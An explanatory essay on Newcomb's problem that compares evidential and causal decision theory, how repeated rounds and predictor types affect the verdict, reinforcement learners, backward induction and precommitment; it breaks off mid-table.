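# Repeated Newcomb problems: whether the rounds are independent and whether a choice can affect a prediction

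## Newcomb's problem and the two assumptions behind the usual verdict

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. If the predictor expects one-boxing, it puts the million in the opaque box, and if it expects two-boxing, it leaves that box empty. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time. The agent knows everything here except what is in the opaque box.

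| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers have disputed the right choice for over fifty years, usually with a single play in mind. If the same agent plays many times, its choice today might change what the predictor expects tomorrow. An agent that knows the game is coming might also prepare for it. The usual verdict depends on ruling out both possibilities.

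### Two calculations

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the expected outcome given that the agent performs the act. An agent that follows EDT therefore treats its own choice as evidence about whether the box is full. If it one-boxes, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box, compared with a 1% chance that the box is full if it two-boxes.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
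- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor can be much less accurate than this. With accuracy *a*, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 1,000,000*a* and two-boxing has an expected payoff of 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a*, so one-boxing comes out ahead when *a* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed whatever they cannot affect. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the box or it isn't, and neither act can change that. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the box is full. CDT uses the same *q* to calculate the expected value of each act.

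- One-boxing: 1,000,000*q*
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *q* is, so the causal agent never needs to estimate *q*. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning it pays more in every column of the table.

Both sides also have arguments that don't rely on calculation. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues on behalf of one-boxers that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while most of those who took two left with a thousand. Two-boxers can ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much as possible. The friend would signal "take both" whether the box was empty or full. Since the agent can work out this advice without the friend, two-boxers say the agent should follow it. The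 chapter answers the point about the one-boxers' wealth by comparing them to people who fly business class, who are richer than people who fly economy but didn't get rich by upgrading.

The same chapter describes another odd result for EDT. Suppose the predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An evidential agent pays, even though the information is relevant and would otherwise be free. If it saw the contents, its choice would give it no further evidence about them, so it would take both boxes. But an agent that is going to take both boxes should expect about $11,000, if the 99% accuracy still holds, whereas paying and then one-boxing leaves an expected $890,000.

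The two camps agree on most of the facts. Agents disposed to one-box end up richer on average, but no agent already facing the boxes can make itself richer by leaving $1,000 behind. The usual verdict is therefore that an agent following CDT takes both boxes and ends up poorer.

### What the verdict assumes

The causal calculation needs to count only the money in the current round's boxes if there is one round, or if there are many *separate rounds*, in which no choice affects the prediction made for any other round. In *linked rounds*, earlier choices affect later predictions. Two-boxing now may therefore leave the opaque box empty in a later round, and a causal agent has to count that loss like any other consequence of its act.

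Repeating the problem does not by itself link the rounds. The narrator in Leslie (1991) has been in the situation twenty thousand times before, each time deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could manage. The rounds are linked if the predictor uses those choices as its data, because each choice then informs later predictions. But the predictor might instead scan the narrator's brain afresh before each play and ignore his past choices, in which case the rounds are separate as long as playing doesn't change the brain's dispositions. The number of plays is the same in both cases, and the choices can be too.

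The other assumption is that the agent cannot *precommit*, or do something beforehand that fixes how it will choose. In the textbook chapter, a demon scans the agent's brain the night before, and a parenthesis adds that the agent knew nothing about this at the time. This detail matters because an agent that had known could have affected the prediction, for instance by signing a binding contract before the scan.

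Either assumption can fail while the other holds. An agent might get a day's notice of a game it will play only once. Another might have no way to commit to a choice in advance, but face a predictor that bases its prediction on the agent's past choices.

### Three senses of independence

People who discuss repeated play often ask whether the rounds are "independent", a word with at least three meanings. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes them as follows. Two propositions A and B are *logically* independent if all four combinations of truth and falsity are possible. A is *probabilistically* independent of B if learning B doesn't change the probability of A, so that P(A | B) = P(A). A is *causally* independent of B if the truth or falsity of B has no causal influence on whether A is true.

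The chapter's example is a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She draws a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass", notices that not studying is more fun in both, and concludes that she should not study. The columns are logically independent of her acts, since she could study and fail or not study and pass. But they are not independent in either of the other senses, because studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. Her dominance reasoning fails because it leaves out this change in probability. With the chapter's utilities weighted by those chances, studying has an expected utility of 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying.

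Whether the two-boxer makes the student's mistake depends on which kind of independence is required. The contents of the opaque box are logically independent of the choice, because a predictor that is right 99% of the time can be wrong, and they are also causally independent of it. But they are not probabilistically independent of it, since P(full | one-boxing) is 0.99 and P(full | two-boxing) is 0.01. EDT requires the columns of a decision table to be probabilistically independent of the acts (or else adjusts the probabilities for each act, as in the calculation above), while CDT requires only causal independence. In ordinary cases like the exam, neither requirement is met, so it took a contrived case like Newcomb's problem to separate them.

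Outside such stories, too, it is common for one event to be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* bases its case for judging acts by their effects on this point. Often the two events have a common cause. The textbook chapter discusses the tobacco industry's old suggestion that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. Someone who believed this, and put the probability of cancer at 80% given smoking and 20% given not smoking, would have evidential reason to stop even though, on that belief, stopping would not prevent cancer. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* says that the trouble for EDT generally comes from acts that correlate strongly with desirable outcomes they do not cause.

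Repeated rounds can have the same structure, with the agent's policy in the place of the gene. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each act in each situation. If an agent one-boxes with a constant probability *p*, making a fresh random draw each round, then the rounds are independent in every sense to anyone who knows *p*, and watching round 1 does not help predict round 2. But an observer who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 can learn from round 1. Before play starts, this observer gives one-boxing in round 2 a probability of 0.5. If the agent then one-boxes in round 1, which is nine times as likely when *p* is 0.9, the observer becomes 90% confident that *p* is 0.9. The probability of one-boxing in round 2 rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

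Nothing passed from round 1 to round 2. The choice in round 1 only revealed something about the policy that produces both choices. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use the same mathematics for a gambling machine that pays out with a constant but unknown probability. If the candidate probabilities *pᵢ* have weights *cᵢ*, a particular sequence of *N* plays with *R* wins has probability

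Σᵢ *cᵢ* *pᵢ*^*R* (1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N* − *R*).

The plays are independent given *p*, so the probability of a sequence depends only on how many wins and losses it contains, not on their order. If we replace winning with one-boxing, the formula gives two one-boxings in a row a probability of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. If the rounds were probabilistically independent for the observer, the probability would be 0.25.

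The same goes for the boxes. Suppose the predictor knows *p* and fills the box with that probability in every round. For the observer, one-boxing in round 1 then raises the probability that the box in round 2 is full from 0.5 to 0.82, even though the choice has no effect on that box. An evidential agent that is unsure of its own *p* will count this in favour of one-boxing, but a causal agent won't. The rounds are still separate, because "separate" and "linked" refer only to causes. All of this assumes that the agent stays the same from round to round, which isn't true of an agent that learns from its results.

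### Three kinds of predictor

Whether the rounds are separate depends a good deal on what the predictor goes by.

A *history-based predictor* forecasts from the agent's past choices, so its rounds are linked. For example, it might fill the box on Tuesday if and only if the agent took one box on Monday.

A *policy-based predictor* knows the agent's probabilities of choosing each act, but not the result of its random draw. It might inspect a program, find that the program one-boxes 70% of the time, and fill the box with probability 0.7. The chance of a full box is then 0.7 whichever act the draw produces. Aryal and colleagues allow such a predictor to make mistakes. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, a predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A program that one-boxes 70% of the time, facing a predictor with α = 0.9,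 finds the box full 66% of the time. At α = 0.5, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.5 regardless of the agent's policy.

An *action-matching predictor* makes forecasts that match the agent's act with a fixed probability. Even if the agent decides by tossing a coin, its forecast is still correct in 99 cases out of 100. The 99% in the problem statement, read literally, describes this kind of predictor.

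Policy-based and action-matching predictors differ little when the agent never randomises, since its policy settles its act. If the agent takes each option half the time, the policy-based predictor can match its act only half the time, while the action-matching predictor is still right 99% of the time. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, observe that most versions of the problem have an action-matching predictor and an agent that cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. They prefer the policy-based version as more realistic for AI because, they argue, a program can at least draw pseudo-random numbers, while someone with its source code could work out the probabilities it uses. This seems right so long as the predictor lacks the seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" draws. A predictor with both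 the code and the seed could replay the draw and predict the act itself.

### Agents that learn

So far, the agent has known the rules and reasoned from them to a choice. A reinforcement learner can start without knowing the rules. It is a program that acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. In Newcomb's problem, the reward is the money it receives. The learner faces the same situation in every round, so its policy is simply its probability of one-boxing.

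A learner's *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one round later counts relative to the same reward now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 one round later and as 8.1 two rounds later. At 0, only the present round counts. Bell and colleagues normally use 0 for problems with a single recurring situation, such as this one.

A *value-based learner* keeps an estimate of the reward of each act and mostly takes the act with the highest estimate. After each round it moves the estimate for the act it took some way towards the reward it received. The size of the step is the learning rate. With a discount factor of 0, the rule is

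new estimate = (1 − learning rate) × old estimate + learning rate × reward.

If a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has an estimate of 6 for one-boxing, then one-boxes and receives 10, that estimate rises to 6.4. Its estimate for two-boxing doesn't change. The simple learners that Bell and colleagues study, called model-free, have only these running estimates, with no representation of a predictor and no theory about why the box is sometimes full.

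Such a learner needs *exploration*, which means occasionally taking an act that it doesn't estimate to be best, to learn that act's reward. Otherwise one unlucky early result could make it avoid a good act forever. In a common scheme called ε-greedy, the learner takes the act with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and some other act with probability ε. With two acts and ε = 0.05, a learner that currently favours two-boxing still one-boxes in about one round in twenty. Another scheme, softmax, gives every act some probability and gives more to acts with higher estimates. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours those acts, and lowering the temperature over time makes the learner settle on the act that looks best. In both schemes, the learner's policy at any moment follows from its estimates, and so from its past rewards.

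Researchers who study learners use smaller sums. In Bell and colleagues' version, the opaque box holds 10 if full and the transparent box holds 5.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 |

The transparent box is now worth half as much as a full opaque box, compared with a thousandth in the original, so the predictor must be more accurate for one-boxing to bring more on average. Against an action-matching predictor of accuracy *a*, one-boxing brings 10*a* on average and two-boxing brings 15 − 10*a*, so one-boxing does better when accuracy is above 75%, instead of 50.05% in the original. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing averages 9.9 and two-boxing averages 5.1.

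Bell and colleagues pair these payoffs with a policy-based predictor that makes no errors about the policy. If the learner one-boxes with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*, whichever act the learner then takes. One-boxing therefore earns 10*p* on average, and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5. For any given policy, two-boxing is better by 5, just as it was better by $1,000 for the causal agent. But the policy's average reward is *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5*p*, so a learner gets 5 a round if it always two-boxes and 10 if it always one-boxes.

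## The view that repetition matters only if earlier choices affect later predictions

Causal decision theorists need no special rule for repeated games. On their view, if a choice does not affect later predictions, the agent should take both boxes in every round, however long the series. If one-boxing in one round makes a full box more likely in the next, the agent should give up the $1,000 whenever the expected later gain is large enough.

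### Separate rounds

Suppose an agent plays 100 separate rounds against a predictor that scans its brain before each one. In round 57, taking the transparent box as well earns the agent another $1,000. It doesn't empty the opaque box in that round or in any of the 43 later rounds. The argument for taking both boxes is therefore the same in round 57 as in a single play.

By then, the agent may have noticed that the box was nearly always full when it one-boxed and nearly always empty when it two-boxed. This record might change the agent's estimate of *q*, but CDT's advice is the same whatever *q* is, as it was in a single play.

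The same holds for the series as a whole. Whatever the 100 boxes contain, taking both every time brings in $100,000 more than taking one every time would have. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, traces the simplest case for two-boxing to the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a matching one for sequences of choices, and he uses such principles to challenge CDT in other puzzles. In separate rounds of Newcomb's problem, though, both principles support two-boxing.

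### What one-boxing buys in linked rounds

Now suppose a history-based predictor simply copies the agent's last choice, filling the box only if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing now costs $1,000, but it puts $1,000,000 in the next round's opaque box. The agent will collect that million whatever it does next time, because both acts include the opaque box. If γ is the discount factor, the million is worth γ × 1,000,000 now, so CDT recommends one-boxing when

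γ × 1,000,000 > 1,000, that is, when γ > 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001.

With the smaller payoffs of 10 and 5, the condition is γ × 10 > 5, or γ > 0.5. The choice has no further effects, because the copying predictor uses only the previous round's choice.

Adding up the rewards of an endless game gives the same result. With the smaller payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9 and a full box in round 1, an agent that always one-boxes gets 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. An agent that always two-boxes gets 15 in round 1 and 5 in every later round, for a discounted total of 15 + 45 = 60. At a discount factor of 0.4, the totals are 16.7 for one-boxing and 18.3 for two-boxing.

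The threshold of 0.001 is very low. Someone who values money a year away at 95% of its present value would still one-box in the original game unless the rounds were about 135 years apart. With the smaller payoffs, the rounds would need to be only about thirteen and a half years apart for two-boxing to become the better choice. (Whether an agent too impatient to one-box has reason to bind itself is a separate dispute.)

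The discount factor can also be read as the player's probability, in each round, that there will be another. Spohn mentions this reading in *Strategic Rationality* when discussing repeated games generally. On this reading, an otherwise perfectly patient agent should one-box against a copying predictor as long as the chance of another round is more than one in a thousand.

A copying predictor that makes mistakes gives a slightly higher threshold. If it copies correctly with probability α, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box next time from 1 − α to α, an increase of 2α − 1. The condition becomes

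γ × (2α − 1) > 0.001,

with 0.5 on the right for the smaller payoffs. At 99% accuracy, the thresholds for γ are 0.00102 and 0.51. For an agent that hardly discounts at all, the condition is just that α exceeds 0.5005, or 0.75 with the smaller payoffs. These are exactly the accuracies above which EDT recommends one-boxing in a single play. The sums are the same, but the evidential agent is counting what its choice indicates about the box in front of it, while the causal agent is counting what its choice does to the next one.

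A predictor might also have a longer memory. Suppose it fills the box with probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the last *n* rounds, so that an agent that one-boxed in seven of the last ten finds the box full 70% of the time. One-boxing now, instead of two-boxing, adds 1/*n* to that probability in each of the next *n* rounds, and then the choice drops out of the predictor's memory. In present value, the extra money is

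(1,000,000/*n*) × (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ).

This exceeds the $1,000 cost when the average of the *n* discount weights, (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)/*n*, is greater than 0.001. For the smaller payoffs, the average must be greater than 0.5. When *n* is 1, the rule is the same as for the copying predictor.

| Rounds in the predictor's memory (*n*) | One-box if γ exceeds (original payoffs) | One-box if γ exceeds (payoffs of 10 and 5) |
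|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.869 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.984 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.998 |

Without discounting, one act of one-boxing would be worth a million dollars in total at any *n*. A longer memory spreads that million over more rounds, so the agent has to wait longer for most of it. One more instance of one-boxing adds 1/*n* regardless of the rest of the agent's record, so an agent that has two-boxed for years has as much reason to one-box now as an agent that has never two-boxed.

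### A known final round

The analysis so far assumed that the game has no fixed end. Suppose instead that the agent knows there will be exactly ten rounds, that it does not discount, and that the box in round 1 is full. Against a copying predictor, the agent takes both boxes in round 10, because there is no round 11 in which it could benefit from having one-boxed.

The agent still does better to one-box in round 9, even though it will two-box in round 10. One-boxing in round 9 gives up $1,000, but it leads the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box in round 10, which the agent gets even when it two-boxes. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the agent one-boxes nine times and then two-boxes, it gets $10,001,000, compared with $1,010,000 if it two-boxes in every round.

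The result is very different if the predictor can work out what the agent has reason to do. It knows that the agent will two-box in round 10, so it leaves the opaque box empty in that round whatever happened in round 9. One-boxing in round 9 therefore gains the agent nothing, and the agent takes both boxes there too. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty in round 9 whatever happened in round 8. This reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, continues to round 1. The agent two-boxes ten times and leaves with $10,000.

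The number of rounds in which the agent loses the incentive to one-box depends on how far ahead the predictor can foresee its choices. Suppose the predictor knows that the agent will two-box in round 10 but in every other round predicts that the agent will repeat its previous choice. One-boxing in round 8 still fills the box in round 9, so the agent one-boxes in the first eight rounds, two-boxes in the last two and receives $9,002,000.

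A predictable last round therefore tends to deprive the agent of the gains from one-boxing in many rounds, rather than only one, if the predictor has enough foresight, but not if it copies. Once the unwinding is complete, a predictor with foresight leaves every box empty regardless of the agent's record, so no choice affects any later prediction. The rounds are then separate, and causal decision theorists recommend two-boxing in separate rounds anyway.

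If the predictor has a longer memory, the incentive to one-box can fade before the last round even if the predictor has no foresight. With the smaller payoffs and a predictor that counts the last ten rounds, one-boxing gives up 5 now but adds 0.1 to the chance of a full box in each remaining round, which is worth 1 per round. An agent that doesn't discount therefore one-boxes only while more than five rounds remain after the current one. With the original payoffs, a single remaining round is enough to justify one-boxing, since a 10% chance of a million is worth $100,000.

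Uncertainty about when the game will end may not stop the unwinding. Spohn objects to treating long games as if they could go on forever, because people can be sure that they will play at most, say, a million times, and backward induction can start from that limit. A copying predictor would still fill the box each time the player one-boxed, so the limit would matter only in the last possible round. Against a predictor with complete foresight, the whole series could unwind.

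Spohn also reports Teddy Seidenfeld's suggestion to make the continuation of a repeated game depend on past cooperation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might offer another round only to agents that have just one-boxed. Suppose that each opaque box has a 50% chance of being full whatever the agent has done. Another round is then worth $501,000 to an agent that will two-box in it, far more than the $1,000 the agent gives up by one-boxing now. One-boxing therefore pays even though it doesn't affect any prediction, so the causal view needs a small amendment. Repetition can also matter if earlier choices affect whether there are later rounds.

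### Whether the repeated game is still Newcomb's problem

Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses repetition to explain why one-boxers and two-boxers disagree. He argues that an agent should take both boxes if it plays once, as causal decision theorists recommend, but only one if it plays an indefinite number of times. In his view, Nozick's description of the problem is ambiguous between the two games, so either answer can seem plausible depending on which game the reader has in mind.

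The argument relies on the comparison between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma in Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Lewis restates it with money. Two separated prisoners are each offered $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other turns down the $1,000. For either prisoner, the four possible payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's table. Taking the $1,000 corresponds to two-boxing, and declining it corresponds to one-boxing.

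Lewis describes each prisoner's situation with three conditions:

1. He can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. Nothing he does now has any effect on whether he gets a million.
3. He gets the million if and only if the other prisoner declines the thousand.

In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a prediction instead of another prisoner's choice. Lewis argues that this difference isn't essential, because one way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of him in the same situation and watch. Another person facing the same choice is usually a poor replica, but even a poor one can be reliable enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. They disagree when the agent's estimate of the replica's reliability, averaged over the two acts, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. For these sums, the threshold is again 0.5005. Lewis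 would take the thousand in both problems.

Woodward's *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* rejects the comparison with the prisoners' dilemma, and Sobel's *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (1991) accepts it only for some versions. In Sobel's cases, the predictor also has preferences, and both predictor and agent prefer a correct prediction of one-boxing to a correct prediction of two-boxing. The usual predictor has no stated interest in what the agent does, whereas Lewis's second prisoner gives up $1,000 to provide the million.

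This difference matters more once the game is repeated. The copying predictor plays tit-for-tat, cooperating if the other player cooperated last time and defecting if the other player defected. Spohn notes that tit-for-tat was the most successful strategy in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A human player using it would still have a reason to abandon it in a known last round, since defecting then gains more and nobody can retaliate, and this is how unwinding starts in the prisoner's dilemma. A mechanical predictor has no such reason, because it gains nothing by leaving the last box empty.

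Besides indefinite repetition, Schmidt-Petri's result also requires the players to respond to each other's past moves, as they normally do in game theory. A predictor that ignores the agent's record doesn't respond in this way, so the causal theorist still advises two-boxing against it, even if the game never ends. Game theory doesn't single out cooperation either. Spohn describes a family of results, known as folk theorems, showing that infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas have infinitely many equilibria, some more cooperative than others. (In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy alone.) In one of them, both players always betray each other. "One-box if the game goes on indefinitely" is therefore good advice against a predictor that will reward it, such as the copying predictor, but not against every predictor.

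A linked game fails Lewis's test for a Newcomb problem. His second condition requires that nothing the agent does now affects whether it gets its million. In a linked game, the agent's current choice can't affect the current million but can affect later ones, and the later ones are the reason for one-boxing. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) writes this restriction into the problem by requiring that participants have no motive to influence what anyone might predict about them in a future episode. He thinks this probably means that nobody may take part twice. He adds that the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 and found it contrary to the spirit of the problem.

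Another of Neal's conditions causes trouble for linked games less obviously. He requires that nothing the participant knows change the probability that the prediction is correct, given the act chosen. He illustrates this with other philosophers' story about a game-show oracle, in which a contestant learns that the oracle asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. Since such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, she can work out that her opaque box is empty before she decides. Neal concludes that the story is really about two transparent boxes, and supporters of EDT and CDT widely agree on taking both in that version.

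An agent that faces a copying predictor and remembers its last choice is in the same position. If it one-boxed yesterday, it knows that today's box is full, so its choice today gives it no evidence about the contents. An evidential agent that cared only about today's money would therefore take both boxes, as a causal agent would. If both agents also care about tomorrow, both count the effect of today's choice on tomorrow's box, and both one-box when γ exceeds 0.001. EDT and CDT agree in this game, so one-boxing in it is no evidence against CDT. The dispute between them has to be settled, if it can be, in separate rounds.

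### The argument from riches

When the rounds are separate, a causal agent can't get rich by influencing later predictions. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines two agents who face the problem every month for many months. Eva always one-boxes and Casey always two-boxes. To keep the rounds separate, Wells stipulates that each agent always believes she is making a one-off decision and that her memory of past rounds is erased. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, Eva averages $900,000 a month and Casey $101,000. After ten years, Eva can expect to have $108 million and Casey about $12 million. One-boxers object that if two-boxers were so clever, they would be rich.

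Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that two-boxers never had a chance to choose a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational" and there was no million there when they chose. He takes this point from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argue that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since the money is in place before they act.

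The reply is easier to assess if we hold the boxes fixed. Over 120 months, Casey can expect 12 full boxes and 108 empty ones, which gives her $12,120,000 if she two-boxes every month. If she had one-boxed every month with the same boxes, she would have collected $12,000,000. Eva, with 108 full boxes, would have collected $120,000 more if she had two-boxed every month. In *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the one-boxer accepts that two-boxing would have earned her $1,000 more, but still thinks she chose correctly.

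Wells supports Lewis's side with a variation in which the opaque box contains a million if an observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and one-boxes every month, while Green has green eyes and two-boxes. Blue becomes far richer, but only because of his eyes, and he gives up $1,000 a month by one-boxing. Wells thinks Eva is in Blue's position. If the predictor goes by some property of the brain that one-boxers tend to have, then Eva regularly gets the opportunity to win a million and Casey rarely does. Wells holds that we can infer who chose better from who ended up richer only if everyone had the same opportunities.

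The one-boxer can accept what Wells says about Blue. Wells notes that EDT also recommends two-boxing in Blue's case, because Blue already knows his eye colour and his choice gives him no further evidence about it. Eva doesn't know whether she has the relevant brain property, and her choice is strong evidence that she does. The one-boxer can add that opportunities in Newcomb's problem go to the people who are going to one-box, rather than depending on something unrelated to choosing, like eye colour, and that everyone can see this in advance.

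Lewis concedes more to this answer than his remark about the irrational suggests. He asks whether one-boxers must at least agree that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagines a predictor that announces it will leave a million only for people who are about to make the choice that EDT recommends against. If EDT recommended against one-boxing, one-boxing would be strong evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it. If EDT recommended against two-boxing, two-boxing would be strong evidence of a million plus a thousand, so EDT would recommend that. If EDT ranked the two acts equally, the predictor would never leave a million, so EDT would rank two-boxing higher by $1,000. Each case is contradictory, so no predictor could carry out this policy and have the agent believe it.

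An evidential decision theorist therefore never has to admit that irrational agents received a reward everyone could foresee. A causal decision theorist has to admit this in Newcomb's problem and sees nothing wrong with it. Lewis calls the result a standoff. Adding rounds doesn't resolve it, since the average payoffs follow from the description of a single round, and Wells says there is no need to test them empirically. He also points out that the "expected return" in the one-boxer's argument is the quantity EDT tells agents to maximise, so assuming that rational agents maximise it assumes the conclusion.

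Wells does offer a repeated game in which EDT's followers end up poorer despite having equal opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, with no added benefit from paying. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay and then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on. The agent can look at the light before choosing or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

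Wells assumes for simplicity that Eva thinks the predictor is perfect. If she sees the light on, paying for the box would show that the predictor expected her to pay, and in that case the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying therefore guarantees her a gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-third chance of the invoice, for an average gain of $2,667, so she pays. If the light is off, she expects to lose $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by taking the box for free, so she pays again. Before looking, she can foresee that she would pay either way and lose $2,000 on average. She does better to spend $2,000 on not looking and then take the box for free, which loses $1,000 on average in total. Casey looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

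The coin gives Eva and Casey the same chance of a cheque every month, so the difference in their wealth comes from how they choose. This is a reason not to treat a record of larger winnings as support for EDT in general, though it doesn't show that Casey was right to two-box in Newcomb's problem.

Lewis's reply doesn't satisfy some causal decision theorists. Spohn accepts two-boxing in a single play, but he shares the one-boxer's intuition that it can't be rational to stay poor when one could get rich. He thinks two-boxers in the repeated game are poor because their idea of rationality is too narrow. Looking ahead from round 1, an agent may expect its choice in round 5 to correlate with the prediction for that round. When round 5 arrives, it will take both boxes because it now treats the prediction as independent of its choice. Spohn calls this a trap and proposes that an agent that recognises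 it should change what it values, giving one-boxing enough extra utility to match what it expected from the earlier standpoint.

He presents the idea as tentative and says it urgently needs a formal treatment. The idea also changes the problem, because one of Neal's conditions is that the agent's utility depends only on the money it receives. An agent that has come to value one-boxing for its own sake no longer meets that condition.

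## The view that a causal agent should commit before the prediction is made

The causal argument for two-boxing assumes that the predictor has already put the million in the box or left it empty. An agent that learns about the game earlier may be able to commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines it. That commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends committing.

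Many one-boxers seem to have this earlier choice in mind. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were following EDT. Many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, a case where EDT recommends taking both. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the predictor will put a million in the box.

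### What a commitment is worth

Suppose the predictor is never wrong, and the agent knows that it will take both boxes unless it changes. The agent can then expect $1,000. If it commits to taking only the opaque box before the prediction, it can expect $1,000,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $999,000 to do so. After the prediction, it should pay nothing, because a commitment would only make it give up the $1,000 in the transparent box.

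If the predictor has accuracy *a*, a commitment made in time is worth the difference between what one-boxers and two-boxers average, which is

2,000,000*a* − 1,001,000.

At 99% accuracy, committing to one-box instead of two-boxing raises the expected payoff by $979,000. This gain falls to zero at 50.05% accuracy, the same threshold above which EDT recommends one-boxing. A causal agent that expects to two-box will therefore accept a free commitment exactly when an evidential agent would one-box without one.

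In 2004, the philosopher Simon Burgess proposed dividing Newcomb's problem into two stages, separated by the moment when the predictor has all the information it will use. In the first stage, the agent can still influence the prediction and should commit to one-boxing. In the second stage it can't, and Burgess agrees with causal decision theorists that it should take both boxes. On his account, whether the agent gets the million depends on what it did in the first stage, and the second-stage choice determines only whether it also gets the $1,000.

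When an agent plays many rounds, each round has its own two stages. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain afresh before each of 100 rounds, and the agent first thinks of committing after it has two-boxed in round 1. It is too late to commit for round 1, but the agent is still in the first stage of the other 99. If it commits to one-boxing now, it will collect a total of $99,001,000 from a perfect predictor. Repetition can therefore help a causal agent even if its choice of boxes never affects a later prediction, because it gives the agent more chances to commit.

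### A contract with a penalty

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends both theories to agents that act several times and observe the results in between. In one example, the agent can sign a contract before the prediction is made. Signing costs $300,000, and the contract requires the agent to pay another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. After signing, the agent can still two-box, but it would gain $1,000 and lose $2,000 by doing so. One-boxing is then better whether the box is full or empty, so CDT recommends it, and the predictor foresees this.

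Everitt and colleagues find that EDT has two natural extensions. An *action-evidential* agent treats only its next act as evidence about hidden facts, such as what is in the box. A *policy-evidential* agent also treats its plans for later acts as evidence. CDT has only one extension, because a causal agent doesn't treat the act it is considering as evidence. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the theories assign the following values to the agent's four possible plans.

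| Plan | Value under both forms of EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then one-box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then two-box | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, then one-box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
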